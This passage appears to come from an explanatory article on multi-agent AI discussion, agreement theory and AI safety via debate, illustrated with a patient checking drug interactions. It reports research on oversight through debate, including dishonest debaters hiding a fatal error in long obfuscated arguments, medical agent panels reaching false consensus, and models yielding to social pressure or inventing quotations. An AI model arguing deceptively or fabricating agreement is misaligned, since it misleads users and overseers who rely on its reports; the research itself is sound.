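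In practice, the systems also have to share the relevant facts and use the ones they receive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on a task that has four possible answers and divides the evidence among the participants. Discussion did worse than both random guessing and a control in which the messages had unrelated content. The patient can avoid this problem by giving every assistant the same facts from the start.

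Using different AI models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the urn model, if the systems are equally hard to sway and all read each other, the group's average belief stays the same. An assistant that is 90% accurate would tend to get worse after a discussion with two that are 60% accurate, while those two would tend to get better.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 80 panels of three different open models. Each panel either discussed a question for three rounds or gave nine independent answers, three from each model, and voted. Voting was right 89.4% of the time and discussion 88.4%. Discussion beat voting in only 83 of 320 comparisons, though many of the rest were ties. Panels did better when their members were more accurate, but variety by itself made no clear difference.

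The remaining way for discussion to help is through arguments that the other systems can check. The gem problem is an example, because a reader who doubts the answer of 595 can redo the sum. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for when this is enough. If each exchange corrects a wrong system with probability c and misleads a right one with probability m, discussion raises average accuracy only while that accuracy is below

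c / (c + m).

For example, if a wrong system has a 30% chance of correcting itself (c) and a right one has a 10% chance of being misled (m), the threshold is 75%, and discussion helps only systems that start below it. One exchange would raise average accuracy from 60% to 66%, but lower it from 85% to 81%. If the systems are already right 90% of the time, a wrong one must be more than nine times as likely to change its answer as a right one for discussion to help. The formula assumes that c and m don't depend on how many of the other systems are right, which is unrealistic if systems tend to follow the majority.

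Some evidence suggests that right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Ferreira and colleagues found more changes from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. In ten of their mixed panels, the vote was right 84.6% of the time before any discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, an increase that contradicts the urn model. Further exchanges produced almost no additional improvement.

They also report that discussion overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in mixed panels and 42.9% in panels that used only one model. These figures may overstate the effect of persuasion, since a system may give a different answer the second time anyway. In the urn example, a wrong 2–1 majority gives way to a right one in 67% of cases without any persuasion.

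### What the same computing cost could buy

A fair test compares discussion with a vote that costs as much. With K systems and T rounds, counting the independent answers as the first, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a discussion costs as much as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers. Here r is the share of the text in an ordinary query that the model writes itself. The second term is the cost of reading the others' answers. If r is one half, three systems discussing for three rounds cost as much as 15 independent answers.

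Ferreira and colleagues limited the vote to nine answers, the same number the discussion produced. They ran this comparison on 23 open models, with three copies of one model in each discussion.

| Share right | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

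Only the difference on common-sense questions was statistically significant. Discussion required processing 3.4 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long. Ferreira and colleagues first found discussion scoring worse by a larger margin, 1.8 points, but traced this to transcripts that exceeded the models' input limits. Other negative results could have the same flaw.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared published results from nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it lost its lead when the one model could give several answers. Against baselines that allowed several answers or had a matched budget, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The sample includes Choi and colleagues' results, so this comparison is only partly independent confirmation of them.

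Most of the direct tests used small or medium-sized models. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models because stronger ones answer so many benchmark questions correctly that discussion has little left to improve. Results could differ on questions that are hard for the strongest current models.

The patient, who has already asked each assistant once, might still benefit from one exchange between them, which improved the ten mixed panels by 2.6 points. But she could expect about the same benefit from asking each assistant twice more in fresh conversations and counting the answers, and she would have much less to read.

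### False agreement in medical panels

A discussion can also make a recommendation look better tested than it is. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside six systems that imitate a team of doctors in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran each system on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, three with text and three with images. In each run, a single model filled every role, from specialist to chair. They used four models for the text questions and four for the image questions, which made 14,400 cases.

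Clinicians and GPT-5.2 first worked out ten types of failure from records of earlier discussions. Gemini 3 Flash then audited every case and marked these failures without interfering.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Repeating first views without adding anything | 98.4% |
| Showing no specialist knowledge despite the assigned role | 42.7% |
| Trusting a role or style of writing over the evidence | 28.8% |
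| Assigning specialists who don't fit the question | 22.7% |
| Changing the conclusion between rounds without new information | 18.5% |
| Stating facts that contradict the case material | 16.6% |
| Leaving a factual conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Overlooking contradictions in the reasons for an answer | 5.5% |
| Overruling a correct minority | 5.1% |
| Ignoring or misusing the image or other required input | 4.6% |

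The 98.4% makes the problem look worse than it is, because a case counted if repetition occurred even once, and repeating a correct answer does no harm. The auditor also marked too many failures. Clinicians who rechecked 400 of its decisions rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had marked and found only six it had missed in the other 200. The higher rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high.

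In one case, three "specialists" all chose option E on a question about cancer staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread. They had used incompatible rules for judging the lymph nodes, so at least one had reached E through faulty reasoning. The model that combined their opinions described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor who read only the summary would have seen three experts agree, with no sign that their rules conflicted.

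Discussion also turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model looking at a pathology image chose the correct option but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other models accepted that the image showed a clamp, and the panel then agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. In another case, the summary kept the view of a two-vote majority that a brain scan was normal, although a dissenting "radiologist" had correctly noticed enlarged ventricles.

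The summary overruled a correct minority in about 4% of checks in the first round and 17–19% in the second and third. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that summaries increasingly rely on earlier discussion without rechecking the evidence. But several of the systems stop once everyone agrees, so the later rounds contain more of the difficult cases, which would raise the rate even if discussion did no harm.

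The discussions brought these risks with little gain in accuracy. Across all 24 combinations of model and dataset, a single model averaged 73.7% accuracy, while the six multi-agent systems averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the multi-agent systems with a vote among several answers from one model, which would have been a harder test.

Giving copies of a model different roles may add less variety than expected. Ferreira and colleagues found that giving three copies of a model nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three tests, and that very different personalities recovered only part of the loss. The personalities were deliberately odd, however, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor and psychologist, and discussion scored 84.2% on 272 medical questions, compared with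 82.4% for a vote, a difference of five questions.

### Keeping a correct minority from giving in

Du and colleagues noticed that copies of ChatGPT were quite "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites later work by Pitre and colleagues in which social pressure led models to agree on a wrong answer.

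Choi and colleagues took the opposite approach, making the copies follow the majority more. Under one rule, a copy kept its answer if most of the panel had given the same answer in the previous round. Under another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73% to 76%, which is still no better than voting at the start. The rules help because the first majority is usually right, but they don't help when only a minority is right.

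Another precaution is to start a discussion only when the systems' independent answers conflict. In *ARMOR-MAD* (2026), K systems use K model calls if their initial answers agree sufficiently, and K + K × T if they discuss for T rounds. Three systems that agree on 60% of questions and discuss the rest for two rounds would need an average of 5.4 calls per question, compared with nine if they always discussed. *HCP-MAD* (2026) begins with two different models and brings in more for a vote if the two still disagree after discussion or simply swap answers. Both designs prevent discussion from spoiling an answer the systems already agree on, but if all the systems make the same mistake at the start, neither design checks it further.

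To make false agreement easier to detect, Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians how the votes split, the dissenting arguments and which answers changed between rounds. They haven't tested whether this leads to better decisions. The patient can do something similar by saving the three original answers before she lets the assistants see each other's. If one then changes its answer, she can ask why. She can check a passage in the medicine's leaflet, but "the other assistants agree" adds nothing to what she knew from the first answers.

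## When do systems that learn from each other come to agree, and on what?

The systems in a discussion read each other's reasoning. Economists and computer scientists have long studied a more limited exchange, in which two parties share only their estimates, such as a 30% chance of harm, and revise them in response. Under strong conditions, the two must end up with the same estimate, but it can be much worse than the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

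### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two parties cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same thing if they meet three conditions:

- They have a common prior, so they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They reason by Bayes' rule and report their estimates honestly.
- Their estimates are common knowledge. Each party knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

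The proof uses the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between the parties. If one party's estimate is 70% in all of them, the average over the set is also 70%. If the other party's estimate were 40% in all of them, the average would have to be 40%. But this is the same average, calculated from the same prior, so the two estimates can't differ, even if neither party knows what evidence the other has.

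Exchanging estimates can bring the parties to this point. Suppose the hospital's assistant has the patient's kidney test and the pharmacy's assistant has her dose. Both use the same figures for the risk of harm from taking the two medicines together: 0% with healthy kidneys and a normal dose, 33% if only the dose is high, 67% if only the kidneys are weak, and 100% if both are true. Both initially treat these four situations as equally likely. In fact, her kidneys are weak and her dose is normal.

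| | Hospital's assistant | Pharmacy's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 83% | 33% |
| After the hospital's assistant states 83% | 83% | 67% |
| After the pharmacy's assistant states 67% | 67% | 67% |

The hospital's assistant doesn't have the dose, so it starts at 83%, halfway between 67% and 100%. The pharmacy's assistant can infer from this estimate that the kidneys are weak, because the estimate would otherwise have been 17%. It moves to 67%, which shows the hospital's assistant that the dose is normal. The two then agree on the correct risk without having mentioned kidneys or doses. Averaging their first estimates would have given 58%.

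### How long agreement takes

The example adapts a formula from *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how long such conversations can last. Aaronson proved that two parties who meet Aumann's conditions will agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δ × ε²)

messages. For agreement to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, that is 1,000 messages. The limit is the same whether each party knows ten facts or ten million.

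The proof tracks the average square of the parties' estimates, taken over all the situations that the prior allows. This average rises as the estimates draw on more evidence. As long as the parties still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, every message raises it by more than δ × ε². The average cannot exceed 1, so disagreement this large has to end. A similar limit on the number of messages, with a larger constant, holds even for very short messages, in which each party states only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to the one an eavesdropper would make.

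Aaronson shows that when two perfect reasoners exchange estimates, the one that has just stated its estimate should expect the other's next estimate to match it on average. When the hospital's assistant states 83%, for example, it expects the reply to be 67% or 100% with equal probability, and the average of those is 83%. By the same rule, someone who thinks a technology has a 90% chance of success should expect a friend who says 5% to move to about 90% on average after hearing this, but few people expect that when they enter an argument.

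The bound covers only agreement between the parties, who can agree just as quickly on a wrong estimate if they start from the same mistaken prior. Reaching agreement can also take too much computation. Aaronson describes a way for parties with limited computing power to imitate perfect reasoners, but he calls it impractical because its running time grows so fast as ε shrinks.

### Agreement without perfect reasoning

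Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the perfect reasoning and the common prior with a condition that a learning system can meet by correcting itself against past outcomes. Their method handles a long series of cases, each in four steps:

1. One party, such as an AI model, looks at its information about the case and states an estimate.
2. The other party, such as a doctor, has different information. She reads the model's estimate and states her own.
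3. They take turns until two successive estimates differ by less than ε.
4. Both learn the outcome before the next case begins.

The condition is called conversation calibration. In some cases, the doctor's estimate is 30% in one round and the model's is 60% in the next. The model meets the condition if the event happened in 60% of those cases, and if the same holds for every other pair of successive estimates. The doctor has to meet it in her own rounds. Conversation calibration groups cases by one party's estimate and the other party's previous estimate, whereas ordinary calibration groups them by one party's estimate alone.

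The condition makes every large revision an improvement. In the cases where the doctor said 30% and the model then said 60%, the event happened 60% of the time. The average squared error is therefore 0.33 for the doctor's estimate and 0.24 for the model's. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point revision. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the parties can't keep making large revisions forever.

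After enough cases, the parties agree within 2 / (ε² × δ) rounds in all but a share δ of cases. If at least a share δ of the conversations last until round k, the parties' average squared error by then is at least k × ε² × δ / 2 lower than that of either party's first estimates. Perfect Bayesian reasoners with a correct prior automatically meet the condition, so Aaronson's result is a special case of this one, apart from a constant.

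The guarantee is weak. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0005 per round. The number of cases known to be enough grows as 1 / (ε⁶ × δ³), which is a billion at the same values, before a constant factor. These are worst-case figures, and real conversations could improve faster with far less data. Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any predictive model approximately meet the condition, whoever it talks to, but the procedure can't correct the doctor.

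Like the weights learned from outcomes, this method suits a hospital that records thousands of similar cases, not a patient with a single question.

### Many parties and many tasks

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studied parties that have neither a common prior nor past outcomes to learn from. If N parties must agree on M tasks, and no task has more than D possible situations, then perfect reasoners need at most on the order of

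M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

messages. The first term covers the messages they exchange until their beliefs could have come from a common prior. Aaronson's bound has no such term. For two parties and a single task, it is simply D, and a task that involves 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations. Nayebi's limits become much higher still for parties with limited computing power and noisy messages.

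This is an upper limit, so agreement could be much quicker. Nayebi also proves that some sets of tasks require at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits of communication. This lower limit doesn't contain D, so the analysis doesn't show that agreement without a common prior must take as long as the upper limit allows. The N² factor looks too high. Nayebi adds up the bits that every pair of parties would need separately, using tasks in which each party holds one number and all must agree on the total. The parties could pass a running total down a line and send the result back, which takes about 2N messages. The dependence on M is more convincing, because settling one task doesn't help with an unrelated one.

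In Collina and colleagues' method, both parties keep correcting themselves against actual outcomes. As a result, the limit on the number of rounds doesn't depend on how many situations are possible, even without a common prior.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Suppose two parties each see one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and must estimate the probability that the bits differ. Whichever bit a party sees, the other is equally likely to match or differ, so both say 50%. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although their two bits together determine the answer. This example meets all of Aumann's conditions. The playing-card puzzle in the previous section has the same structure.

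*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and a condition that rules out such failures. Whenever the pooled evidence allows better estimates than giving the same figure in every case, at least one party must be able to do slightly better than that constant figure using only its own evidence. The two-bit puzzle fails this condition because neither party can do better than 50% alone, although together they can be certain.

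They also prove that, whatever their prior, perfect reasoners who agree are at least as accurate as the best formula that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of evidence. In the kidney example, weak kidneys add 67 points to the risk and a high dose adds 33, so such a formula gives the right answer, and reasoners who agree must reach it too. For the two bits, the best such formula always gives 50%, so the guarantee only rules out doing worse than guessing.

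Parties lose more evidence if they exchange recommendations instead of probabilities. The following example restates a problem from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026). The probability that "yes" is right starts at 50%. It moves up or down by 20 points depending on the first of three hidden facts, by 15 points depending on the first two together, and by 10 points depending on all three. One system knows the first and third facts, and the other knows the second.

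If the systems exchange only yes-or-no answers, every message repeats the answer supported by the first fact, because a fact worth 15 points can't outweigh one worth 20 and neither system learns enough to use the third fact. That answer is the wrong choice in a quarter of cases, when the facts worth 15 and 10 points both support the other answer. If the systems exchange exact probabilities, three messages convey all three facts.

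Giving every assistant the same facts from the start, as advised earlier, avoids both problems.

### Which conditions language models fail

Language models don't clearly meet any of Aumann's conditions. Models with different training have no common prior, and even copies of the same model share one only approximately. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI decisions, calls applying Aumann's theorem to discussions between language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem."

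Their estimates are also poorly calibrated. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), every group of models was overconfident before its members exchanged anything. The models were mostly small, though, and the researchers chose statements likely to cause disagreement, so the overconfidence may look worse than usual. The correction that Collina and colleagues' method relies on is seldom possible in ordinary use, because a chatbot rarely learns whether its advice was right.

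Shi and colleagues tested how much calibration matters when language models work together. Two copies of a model each saw a map of the same small maze with half the squares hidden, but the two maps together showed every square. The copies took turns for four rounds before choosing each move, and succeeded if they got every move right. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, all older or smaller than the strongest current models.

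For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and for the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was small. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, using that probability and the previous one. With the corrections, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

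Part of this improvement came from the mazes themselves, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule that simply removed up and left as options worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, so it had probably learned something about how to interpret the model's stated probabilities.

Sending more text didn't help. When two copies of GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-4.1-mini exchanged whole responses, almost no attempts succeeded, although GPT-5.4-nano alone solved more than 85% of the mazes with the full map. The corrected probabilities alone worked better. This is one artificial task with 30 test mazes, but it shows that a model can fail to use information from another model.

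Language models can fail to reach any agreement. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) studied groups in which some agents misbehave. Classical theory guarantees that a method for reaching agreement exists if fewer than a third of the agents misbehave, but language models that relied on their prompts sometimes failed to agree even then.

### Training systems on each other's outputs

Systems can also learn from each other during training, which changes how they answer every later question. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained pairs of image-recognition networks together. Each network tried to predict the correct label for a picture and also to match the probabilities that its partner gave to every label. The first network minimized

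error on the correct label + Σ p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁), summed over all labels,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to a label. The sum is zero when the networks give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The second network did the same with the roles reversed.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 possible labels.

| Pair of networks | Trained alone | Trained together |
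|---|---|---|
| Two small | 69.0% and 69.0% | 71.2% and 70.8% |
| Large and small | 78.7% and 69.0% | 79.0% and 70.7% |
| Large and medium | 78.7% and 73.7% | 80.3% and 77.4% |
| Two large | 78.7% and 78.7% | 80.3% and 80.1% |

Even the large network improved when it trained with a weaker one. When the small network instead learned from a large one that had already finished training, it reached only 69.5%. Both networks soon learn to label a picture of a fox correctly, but they differ in how likely they rate the other possible labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to match each other's ratings helps both networks label new pictures.

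Without the correct labels to keep them from drifting into a shared error, two networks could match perfectly by giving the same wrong answer to everything. The survey *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020) describes a related method in which each network first learns from the labels on its own and only later do the networks imitate each other.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that mutual learning makes the networks more alike. Even so, when the task was to recognize the same person in pictures from different cameras, combining networks that had trained together gave better results than combining networks that had trained alone. But a user who wants a second opinion also needs the systems to disagree when one of them is wrong. The invented figures below, for two systems that answer yes-or-no questions, show how training together could improve each system and still make the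 pair less useful as a check.

| | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Each system is wrong | 30% | 25% |
| Both are wrong | 12% | 20% |
| They disagree | 36% | 10% |
| An agreed answer is right | 81% | 78% |
| Share of one system's errors that the other contradicts | 60% | 20% |

Joint training helps someone who uses only one of these systems. Someone who asks both and checks with a pharmacist whenever the systems disagree has fewer questions to check, but misses an error on 20% of questions instead of 12%.

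Today's language models learn from each other less directly, when developers train one model on another's output. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research in which models trained this way gave even less varied output than the models they learned from. Training on the output of several models may not solve the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

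*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measured how much descriptions varied when sixteen models from ten families each described the same psychotherapy cases. On average, their descriptions were only as varied as 1.69 completely distinct ones would be, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers from a single model. The study doesn't show that the models became similar by learning from each other, since similar training data could have the same effect.

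A developer could test for the effect by measuring how often two systems make the same mistake before and after one trains on the other's output. An institution that relies on second opinions could keep one system out of any such exchange and check that it still catches errors the others share.

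## Can a person who knows less than the systems judge a debate between them?

When two systems disagree, each can look for mistakes in the other's answer. Unlike a discussion, a debate doesn't have to end in agreement, because a judge decides between the arguments. The patient could ask one assistant to argue that her two medicines are safe together and another to argue that they aren't. She knows less pharmacology than they do, so the debate helps her only if the right answer is easier to defend to her than the wrong one.

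### Narrowing a question until the judge can check it

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses, and developers would train the systems by having them play this game many times.

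The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A system with a false answer must keep its whole case believable, while its opponent needs to expose only one false statement that the case depends on. In an example from Irving and colleagues, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller can find out how long a passport takes, even though they could never compare every argument for every destination.

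A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument through a very large case. Irving and colleagues show this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are in the range 1–50 and how many in 51–100. If her two counts add up to 26, at least one of them is false, and Bob picks out a false one. She then splits that range in the same way. After at most seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, such as 99, is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 99 is 9 × 11. For the primes up to a million, 20 splits would be enough.

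Irving and colleagues also describe the method's power in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they require. A judge who can make only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP when shown a proposed solution, because solutions to these problems are quick to check. By watching a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE probably includes many problems that are not in NP. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments.

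Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly without a debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels to support different answers. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the researchers say that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals is genuine. An assistant can invent a quotation from a medicine's leaflet, so the patient has to look up the passage herself.

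### Arguments too long to check

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and human debaters, mostly on simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. They found what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find, according to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of their report.

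Suppose a debater defends a false answer with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may have established that the answer is false, perhaps by solving the problem another way, without finding the wrong step. If it picked a step at random, it would find the error in about one debate in 200. It could instead claim that the argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could claim the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

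Requiring debaters to write out every step in a form people can check would avoid the problem. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the resulting argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different set of rules:

1. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
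2. The other system, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two systems repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. If a 200-step argument seems to have a flaw somewhere, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the steps, and the prover then has to show that a particular probability is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover.

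Correct arguments can also lose under these rules. An argument with 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, has a 37% chance of being sound if each step is 99% likely to be true, and a 90% chance if each is 99.9% likely. Hardly anyone could tell 99% from 99.9%, so the estimator can defeat such an argument even when it is correct. An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. For example, a programmer who claims that some code works could offer so many tests that the claim remains likely even if the reviewer doubts each one.

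The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. The result concerns idealized players, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such debates.

### What people get right after a debate

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions that system. The experimenters usually assign the answer, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

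In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and debate made both human and model judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used model judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same material as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage also shrinks in the story experiments when the judge can see the text. This suggests that part of the benefit came from the debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

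*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic. They then did the same with a more specific pair of statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

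In one debate, the first debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, citing a 1973 ban and Concorde's entry into service in 1976. The second replied that the government had only funded research and then given up, and that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but the experiment's rules forbade participants to look anything up, so a reader who doesn't remember it has only the debaters' word.

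| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote of three judges weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second row covers 92 people. After the debate, 19 of them (35% of those who started out wrong) switched from the false statement to the true one, and four (11% of those who started out right) switched from the true statement to the false one. By the formula c / (c + m) from the section on discussion, a debate with these rates would help only people who would otherwise be right less than about 77% of the time.

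After the debate, 53 of 92 answers were right, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group's accuracy before the debate had also been unusually low. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is probably a better estimate of the effect. People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the false statement.

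Consultancy left people slightly less accurate and much more confident. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. The debate group's final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, and with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, close to the 62.8% expected from three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence got only two more groups right, which is weak evidence that it works better than a simple majority. Letting people discuss the debate with each other for up to ten minutes didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

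High confidence after a debate was some sign that the answer was right. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments reached that level.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit on a subject where people have stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them between rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

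Debate made both groups about seven points more accurate. The paper's figure of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views compares debate with consultancy, and consultancy made that group less accurate. Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than people would have gotten by always answering 50%. People were overconfident in both cases.

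### Judges who already have an opinion

Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks, could undermine debate because a judge may reward the side she agreed with at the start. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people with false general beliefs gained more than the others, so they could still be persuaded despite those beliefs.

Judges can also give in too easily to a persuasive consultant. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the consultant correctly contradicted a judge, 75% of judges switched to the right answer. But when the consultant wrongly contradicted a judge who was right, only 49% of judges kept their answer, and only 40% of those with mainstream views did. A long conversation with one assistant puts the patient in a similar position, although her assistant is probably right more often than a consultant whose side the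 experimenters choose at random.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied the more realistic case in which people know that a system is usually but not always right. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The system's answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning the system.

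| | Share of final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 75% |
| People who read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| People who did not | 69% |

The four-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People who had seen both sides moved less towards the system's answer and were more accurate on the questions the system got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this last result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, but they note that Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern with model judges.

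Extra research didn't solve the problem. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 paid freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. One group also received a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written. The groups were right 73% and 74% of the time, no better than if they had copied GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Starting from a proposed answer may have led them to look for support for it. A user who starts with two conflicting answers at least has a reason to look for evidence on both sides.

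### Can a weaker model be the judge?

Using a model as judge would save time but is less reliable. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on general tests.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
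| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the human judges even without a debate, probably because they had learned the facts in training. A user with these questions would have done better to ask one of those more accurate models than to judge a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

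They also told some model judges to start from a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6%. They had told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

Rahman and colleagues had more success giving model judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of different kinds of people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without such profiles and 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues' judges with assigned beliefs did not outperform people, so the benefit may depend on the topic or on how strongly a model holds to its assigned beliefs.

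Elasky and colleagues studied a simpler format, in which one system proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Neither system has to defend an answer it would reject. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two.

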